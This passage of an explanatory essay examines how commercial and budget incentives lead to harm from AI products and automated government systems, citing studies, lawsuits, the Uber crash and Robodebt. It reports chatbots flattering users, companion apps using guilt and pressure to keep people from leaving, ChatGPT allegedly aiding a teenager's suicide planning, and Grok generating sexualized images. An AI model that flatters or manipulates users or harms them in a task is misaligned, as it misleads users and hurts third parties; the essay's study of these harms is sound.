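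Before the release, OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. But the testers did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem. None of the tests required for a launch measured it either, even though OpenAI's own rules for its models had an entire section against sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025).

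The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good scores on its standard tests and a small trial in which users liked the new model. It launched the model, and later said this was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid more attention to the testers. It promised to let problems with a model's behavior block future launches even when trial results look good.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, so it is better evidence of what went wrong than of why. OpenAI tracks usage as well as ratings in its trials, but it gives no figures for either and doesn't explain how much revenue mattered. A charity trying to please its users could have made the same mistake with the same ratings. OpenAI also reversed the change quickly, so it probably didn't want a model that flattered people so openly. The reversal is weaker evidence about whether it wanted milder flattery,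 which users might enjoy without noticing.

### Experiments on flattery and attachment

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found flattery in all kinds of advice. The 11 models they tested, from several developers, endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time on average.

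They then asked 800 Americans to discuss with a chatbot a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that endorsed the person's actions or one that disapproved of them. After eight rounds, people who had used the flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and said they were 13 percent more likely to return.

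So the flattering chatbot would have scored higher on ratings or expected return visits. Part of the harm would fall on the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot and might be less likely to get an apology. In the researchers' experiments with imagined disputes, participants read a chatbot's answer and wrote a letter to the other person. Three quarters of those who read a critical answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who read a flattering one.

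But the live experiment measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not what they later did. It also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so criticism may account for some of the difference. And people who welcome support after a quarrel are not necessarily worse off, because sometimes they were in the right.

A four-week experiment provides better evidence about lasting use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of an open model by directly adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

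After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. A developer who relied on first impressions would greatly overestimate how much people like a warm chatbot in the long run. People didn't find the warm versions any more helpful, even at the start.

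The warm versions did, however, increase attachment. They made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 points each. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, though this estimate is fairly uncertain. Over the month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

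Some companion apps try to keep people at the moment they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps and recorded the replies. Five of the apps sometimes answered with guilt, pressure or a hint of something interesting to come:

| App | Share of goodbyes that met with manipulation |
|---|---|
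| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. That fits the incentive argument, but a single app isn't enough to separate the effect of its legal form from that of its business model or its purpose. The audit also doesn't show whether the other companies designed their apps' clingy farewells, which the models could have learned from fiction and role-play.

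The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this effect, and anger explained some of the response to pushier replies. Enjoyment explained none of it, but a company that counted messages would still record the extra ones as a success.

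### What plaintiffs allege and companies answer

These experiments found modest effects, mostly in short conversations with adults. The lawsuits against chatbot companies concern deaths, delusions and children, and rely more on individual stories.

Some of the first such lawsuits were against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to one of the characters. She alleged that the company had designed the product to draw children in. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. In November 2025, Character.AI gave up a group of users by stopping under-18s from having open-ended conversations.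 Two months later, it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, which left the allegations about the product's design undecided.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide at 16. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes their allegations that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with him despite his obvious distress, helped him plan it, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation.

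In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to affirm whatever users say because longer conversations bring the company training data, subscriptions and a higher valuation. One of the state's examples is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he was making a historic mathematical discovery. ChatGPT then told him he needed the paid version to develop his theory, and he bought it. Adler later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent.

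The example shows flattery leading to a sale, but not that anyone at OpenAI planned this. Florida also quotes a diary entry by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saying that making money "sounds great and all". The entry is internal evidence of a financial motive, but he wrote it years before ChatGPT existed, and it was about turning the nonprofit into a company.

Florida cites *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialized less. This finding doesn't establish that heavier use caused the difference, because the researchers assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation but not to different amounts of use. Loneliness may have led some people to talk to the chatbot more.

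Eight states made a similar claim when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and having it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

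OpenAI replied that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or similar purposes (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also pointed to its break reminders, which a company trying only to maximize time on its product would have no reason to add. But an average is weak evidence about the heaviest users. If 2 percent of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 11 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

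Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the incidents in the states' suits may all date from before August, when OpenAI released a version of the product for teenagers, with stronger protections. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported in October that some of those protections did not work as intended.

Internal documents could help settle what the companies intended. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about a leaked set of Meta's rules. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), the rules allowed Meta's chatbots to flirt with children as young as eight. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The document shows that Meta approved the behavior,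 but not that it did so to increase use. OpenAI's records may reveal more about motive. New York has demanded OpenAI's documents on user engagement and retention as part of a separate investigation led by New York and California, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

A chatbot can also contribute to harming people other than its user. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised the gunman. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

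### Would harmed customers leave?

There is some evidence that the threat of losing customers could deter a company from harming them. In the final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticize it to others. Needy and coercive messages had the largest effect. People in the four-week experiment also came to like the cold chatbots more, so a patient company might profit from a less clingy product.

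The threat of losing customers is weak, however, if only a few suffer. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month and customers stay for 20 months on average. A more flattering version harms one in ten, who quit after five months, but keeps the rest for 25. For every 100 customers, revenue rises from $40,000 to $46,000. Flattery would reduce revenue only if it harmed more than a quarter of customers.

Harmed customers may also stay. If those ten became dependent and kept paying for 40 months, revenue would reach $53,000, and the company's figures would show them as its most loyal customers. People can become very attached to a particular chatbot. Replika users responded with something like grief when the app removed erotic role-play. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old one for subscribers within days. Some of them may have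 found GPT-4o more useful, so the protest doesn't prove dependence.

Customers also have to notice the harm. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest. Someone who loses a friend after taking its advice may blame the friend. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

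When a child uses a product, the person who might object is often someone else. A parent can't cancel a free account they don't know about, and a 13-year-old may value a chatbot because it never disagrees. OpenAI says users under 18 need a parent's permission, but Florida alleges that it does nothing to verify their ages. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and promised stronger protections. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has likewise asked for industry-wide rules, as one would expect of companies in a race.

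### When the victims are not customers

The threat of losing customers protects people who never used the product even less. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the altered pictures in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

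The harm was a side effect for xAI, unless the company also wanted the images. It was foreseeable, since xAI had released an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting the previous August. Musk put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences.

On January 9, 2026, X began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok on the network. This may have discouraged some abuse, because payment details make people easier to identify, but it also meant X was charging for the feature. Within a week, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian officials had opened investigations.

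Leaving X would not have protected the women, because anyone could upload their photographs. The images may have helped the company by attracting attention and subscribers, at least until governments intervened. No public evidence shows that xAI allowed the images for that reason, and carelessness would also explain the missing safeguard. But X announced a block within about three weeks of the first wave of requests, which suggests that the company could have built one before releasing the feature.

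## Responsibility spread over many hands

Musk blamed Grok's users for the sexualized images, although xAI had built the tool and X published the results. When several parties contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, and each may have less reason to prevent it.

### Why blame is hard to place

The political theorist Thompson (1980) called this difficulty in government the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Punishing individuals may be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm, while punishing only the organization treats its careless and careful members alike.

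Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that people give up too soon on holding individuals responsible. In Thompson's view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

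Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If it excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. But Thompson accepts that some harms are far larger than individuals' separate mistakes can account for, even after an inquiry has found everyone who made a mistake.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on four barriers to accountability in computing that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. The first is many hands. The others are the habit of treating software bugs as unavoidable, the temptation to blame the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. In the bookkeeping example, the firm could call the mistaken debt report an unavoidable bug, its customer could blame the computer, and the license could disclaim liability for errors.

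### One error and five parties

Suppose that five parties had a part in that report. Each could have prevented it, and each has something to say in its defense:

| Party | What would have prevented the error | What it can say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Including dates of birth in its records | The names were accurate |
| Model developer | Testing how often the model confuses people with the same name | The model is general-purpose, and its documentation warned of errors |
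| Bookkeeping firm | Blocking reports unless name and address both match | Its terms told customers to check every report |
| Small business using the assistant | Writing to the woman before reporting a debt | It bought the software because it had no staff for such work |
| Employee who approved the report | Noticing the wrong address | There were 200 reports to approve that day |

All five statements could be true, so the woman might not know which party to sue.

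Spreading responsibility can weaken incentives to prevent harm even if the victim is fully compensated. Suppose a mix-up happens once in 10,000 reports and costs the victim $50,000, an average of $5 per report. Any one of five parties could prevent it with a check that costs $2 per report. A party that had to pay the whole loss would run the check. If a court divided the loss equally, the five would still pay for all the harm, but each would save only $1 per report by spending $2 on the check, so none would run it.

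The parties could solve this by paying one of themselves to check, but that is difficult when they negotiate separately or cannot see whether the check took place. Separate negotiation is also why Tsoy's model provider may invest too little in safety. A court could instead charge the whole loss to the party able to prevent it most cheaply, but it would first have to identify that party.

### The moral crumple zone

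Blame often falls on the person closest to the accident, whom Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for an important water level. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

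In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. They mishandled the plane, and all 228 people aboard died. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, and notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

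Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, to form mainly after sudden, well-publicized accidents.

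Fear of blame can also change how people use a machine. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, software that gives American patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform a doctor's decision. But doctors who fear losing their licenses for overprescribing rely heavily on it, and some patients with chronic pain struggle to get the medicine they need. Doctors can justify their decisions by citing the score, while the maker can still say that the decisions were theirs.

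### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the crash in detail.

The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds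 before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and thought an attentive one would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber's self-driving unit had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

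Uber had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, although rivals such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Managers could use cameras in the cars to check whether operators were paying attention, but rarely did.

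Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona. Polk (2019), a county attorney who reviewed the evidence, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment (Newsday, 2023), and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

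Vasquez's case only partly fits Elish's idea. She neglected the main task Uber had given her, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible. But the board concluded that Uber's safety culture had contributed to her distraction, and no one at the company was charged for that. US law also bars the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a victim's family cannot use the fullest account of a company's failings.

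The case is weaker evidence about motive. One operator costs less than two, but Uber had also installed a tablet that made the job simpler. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber disabled the automated braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which is an engineering reason. The crash was also expensive for Uber, so a company that cared only about money might have kept the second operator if it had judged the risk correctly.

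### When more hands make a system safer

Sharing a task among several people can also prevent accidents. Suppose one operator misses one hazard in ten. A second, equally careful operator who watches independently would reduce the misses to one in 100, and adding automatic braking that fails one time in five would reduce them to one in 500. A company that removed both the second operator and the braking would make misses 50 times as common. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and made Volvo's emergency braking available again.

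This arithmetic assumes that the safeguards are independent and that nobody becomes less careful because of the others. If two operators trust each other too much and each misses four hazards in ten, 16 percent of hazards will get past both, which is worse than one careful operator would do alone.

Hoffmann describes a double check that failed. ETS, a testing organization, used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take an English test required for British visas. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings, which should have raised doubts about the software. The reviewers nevertheless declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and called the rest questionable. British officials canceled visas based on these results and began deportations. Hoffmann suspects that the reviewers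 trusted the software too much, in which case the second reviewer would have repeated the first one's error.

### Who is harmed and who pays

Databases of AI incidents give only a rough idea of whether these problems are common. They include many harms from simple, single-purpose systems, so a model's power is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The databases largely omit harms that build up slowly, such as the effect on students who rely too much on AI.

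*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent analysis, combines three public databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. It cites earlier research showing that the victims are often third parties, groups or society at large, not the system's users. Malicious use accounts for 43 percent of the incidents. In nearly half of these malicious-use incidents, the records name no organization that provided or deployed the system, so a victim might not know whom to sue.

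It can also be hard to tell whose intention caused the harm. In 48 of the 200 incidents Hoffmann sampled, the records did not show whether someone had built a tool to do harm or had misused an ordinary one.

Who pays is even less clear. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to collect the responses that news articles reported for 9,705 database entries, and found responses for about 6,900 of them. The researchers added nine types of response to an existing classification, including compensation, court action, switching off a feature, and denying the problem. At least one of the nine appeared in more than three quarters of the entries they classified.

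That does not mean most victims received money, since a denial counts as a response as much as a payment does. The researchers also used only one article per entry, usually the first in the record, so they would miss a settlement reached years later. They did not check whether companies did what they had announced. Lawsuits attract more attention than quiet repairs, so news reports probably exaggerate the role of the courts and understate how much companies fix on their own.

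### What companies tell their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues also examined whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI later causes. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They must disclose a harm to outsiders only if it could become a financial risk for the company.

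The researchers collected 18,229 filings by 328 organizations that had provided or deployed AI involved in at least one incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. They checked the models' work against a human coder's. They counted an incident as disclosed if a company involved had warned of the same type of risk, even if the warning didn't mention the particular product or predict the event.

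Most of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. For 1,901 of the incidents, company filings from before and after could be compared. In 845 of these, the company warned of that type of risk both before and after the incident. In 99 it warned only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand. In the other 950, about half of the 1,901, it never disclosed the risk.

Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, including errors, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the filings of its parent company, Alphabet, already warned of that type of risk. That month, a change to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to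 80 percent, and Alphabet's filings did not warn of this type of risk before or after.

The result depends partly on how closely a warning has to match. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and then counted any warning about AI harm as a match:

| What counts as a match | All incidents never disclosed | System failures never disclosed | Harms to society never disclosed |
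|---|---|---|---|
| Same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same one of 7 broad categories | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any warning about AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The gap between the two kinds of harm is much smaller when broad categories are used, partly because they combine very different things. For example, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers counts as a warning about damage to public information. Even with the loosest match, a quarter of the incidents involved companies that had disclosed no AI harm of any kind.

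The gap also appears within individual companies, so differences between companies do not explain it either. Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 66 percent of its system failures but for none of its harms to society. For Meta, the figures were 61 and 4 percent. Companies had also disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58 percent of incidents when they only provided the system, but for 24 percent when they only deployed someone else's. Deployers may regard AI risk as their supplier's problem, or they may cover it with general warnings about defective products.

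### What silence in a filing means

These results support one premise of the incentive argument, that part of the harm falls on other people and costs the company little. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or sue, but harms to society, like the misinformation Weil mentions, rarely give anyone a legal claim. The pattern is similar for fraud, where filings did not cover 42 percent of incidents, many of which involved criminals who used a company's platform to cheat other people.

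But a missing warning shows only that the company did not treat that kind of harm as important to investors. The study measured disclosures, not costs, so it cannot rule out that the company was wrong. An incident can also seriously harm its victims yet be too small to matter to shareholders in a company as large as Amazon or Apple, both of which rarely disclosed the relevant risk.

A company's failure to disclose a risk also does not show that incentives caused the harm. A careful company could omit a risk because it expected no financial loss, and still work hard to prevent it. A company can also disclose a risk and let it continue. Tesla had already warned of the type of risk involved in 93 percent of its incidents. To test whether incentives cause harm, researchers would have to compare how often similar companies hurt people when they face different costs for doing so.

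The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but this trend is also hard to interpret. Companies added warnings at about the same time as one another, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6 percent of new warnings followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. This looks more like companies adopting standard language about AI than learning from their own mistakes. The filings still mentioned almost no harms to society.

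The databases are skewed toward large, English-speaking companies. The sample also excludes companies that did not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which had more incidents on record than any company in the study except Alphabet.

### Reporting incidents and effects on others

Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the matched incidents in their filings. Hoffmann therefore wants governments to require incident reports that include details of the AI system involved. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Regulators can learn from these private reports, but customers and journalists cannot use them to pressure a company.

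Some evidence suggests that publicity reduces harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after mining companies had to include their safety records in financial filings. In another study, an independent audit published how AI systems' error rates differed between groups of people, and the companies then reduced those differences. But mine injuries are easier to count than the effects of disinformation. A duty to report known incidents could also discourage companies from looking for them, unless regulators investigate independently.

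A broader remedy would require companies to disclose their important effects on other people, even when those effects cost the company nothing, a standard called impact materiality. European sustainability rules already combine it with the investor's standard, but none of their ten topics is specific to AI. Companies reporting under these rules are less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or customers, so they may still give the least attention to the people with the least influence over them.

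Disclosure can also become a formality. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of breaches regardless of their actual risk, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would be breached. Allmendinger and colleagues note that some of the clearest improvements after AI incidents followed outside pressure. Meta, for instance, shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities fine companies for harms that no individual can sue over, which would also make those harms material to investors. European law already allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI.

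Fining a company doesn't settle who inside it should have acted. Thompson proposes that organizations appoint additional people with precisely defined duties to look for structural weaknesses and recommend or make changes, so that everyone would know whom to blame if they failed. The NTSB similarly urged Arizona to have a group of experts review a developer's safety plan before allowing tests on public roads. More than a year and a half after Herzberg's death, the state had not created such a process.

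Thompson's overseers would need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements conflict. The people who know most about an organization's weaknesses usually work there or depend on colleagues who do, and an overseer who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to overlook problems.

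## Agencies that automate to save money

Ministers and officials can gain politically or professionally by promising to cut a government agency's budget. They may then push costs onto other people much as a company would, even though the agency has no shareholders and its staff usually earn nothing extra when it overcharges a citizen.

Suppose a welfare office flags 1,000 people it may have overpaid. Of these, 200 owe $1,000 each and 800 owe nothing. Checking each case by hand costs $150. The office can instead use a computer to send everyone a demand for $1,000, at $10 a case. If it does, 500 of the people who owe nothing pay because they can't find their old payslips.

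| Method | Cost | Money collected | Apparent saving | Taken from people who owed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every case by hand | $150,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Demand money from everyone | $10,000 | $700,000 | $690,000 | $500,000 |

An office that has promised savings does much better with the second method, because a false debt counts as a saving until somebody overturns it. A minister who wants to look tough on fraud can announce the total, and voters can't tell how much of it is real. The people receiving the demands are often poor and can't switch to another welfare office. They may also find it difficult to sue, since the law often protects governments from claims for damages. A contractor paid only to deliver working software also has little financial reason to check whether the debts exist.

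### How averaging produced false debts

Australia ran a scheme with many of these features, later known as Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court describes how it worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. It issued a debt to anyone who did not explain a discrepancy. It could then reduce their later benefits, keep their tax refunds or take money from their bank accounts.

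Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging gave the right answer only for people with steady incomes. A single woman might have earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed unemployment benefit for the second half. From September 2017 the benefit was $538.80 a fortnight, according to YourLifeChoices, an Australian consumer website. Recipients could earn $104 a fortnight before their benefit was reduced. It fell by 50 cents for each dollar they earned between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

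The woman earned nothing while unemployed, so she was entitled to the full benefit. But if the computer spread her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, she would seem to have earned $1,000 in every one:

| Per fortnight | While working | While unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $538.80 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $16.20 |

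The government would appear to have overpaid her by $522.60 a fortnight, or $6,793.80 over the half-year. She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from an employer she left long ago.

Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who works full-time in the summer and studies the rest of the year has the same problem as the woman in the example.

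### Legal warnings and a savings target

A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, investigated how this had happened and published the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The scheme began amid "a powerful drive for savings", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although the evidence before the commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule. In its May 2015 budget, the government expected a package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt (all Australian figures here are in Australian dollars).

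Officials had good reason to doubt the method before the scheme began. In 2014, the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials briefed Morrison that the law would have to change.

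The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared. Morrison rejected the criticism.

Another warning came from a pilot in mid-2015, in which about 60 percent of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department but never finalized it. The commission thought either she had preferred to hear the results orally or her staff had been afraid to give her bad news.

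The low response rate mattered because a person who didn't reply could receive a debt calculated by averaging. The department later said that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. That figure doesn't prove the debts were owed, because some could have arisen only because people didn't reply.

By early 2017 the scheme had drawn so much public criticism that, in the commission's view, the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it. Instead, ministers defended it, and the government used the media to attack recipients who complained. The commission also found that the head of the department stopped work on legal advice, fearing that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. Savings were still a motive, but by then ministers and officials also had reputations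 to protect.

### What Robodebt cost

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each. Some still had a debt after officials recalculated it properly. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme.

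The scheme also lost money. When the report came out, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese cited its estimates that the scheme had cost $971 million to run and wind back and had saved $406 million, a net loss of $565 million (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). Later compensation increased the loss, and The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost at more than $2.4 billion.

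These losses complicate the incentive argument, because a government that cared only about its budget would have done better without Robodebt. But the promised savings helped the 2015 budget, while most of the costs came years later, when other ministers had to deal with them. Politicians and officials who expect to have moved on by then have little reason to fully consider those costs.

Victims received little compensation at first. Besides refunding or canceling debts, the government distributed $112 million in 2022 under a court settlement. More than half of the recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

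The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, the court approved up to $475 million more in compensation. Most claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or apply for more if they can show greater losses. Services Australia expects individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

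Refunds alone would not have removed the incentive. Even if the welfare office in the first example had to return the $500,000 it took from the 500 people who owed nothing, demanding money from everyone would appear to save $190,000, compared with $50,000 for checking by hand. The office would prefer to check by hand only if it also had to pay each of those people more than $280 in compensation.

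### The Netherlands and Michigan

Harsh rules and suspicious officials caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, whereas the main fault in Australia was a formula. NL Times (2020) reports that, from 2012, the Dutch tax authority regarded parents as fraudsters if they filled in documents incorrectly or paid too little of their own childcare costs, and that it treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion. It could then reclaim everything a family had received. One couple's penalties grew to €170,000.

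*Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations between 2004 and 2019, and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) puts the number of children removed at 3,104. Some of these families may have had other problems, so neither figure measures how many children would have stayed at home without the scandal.

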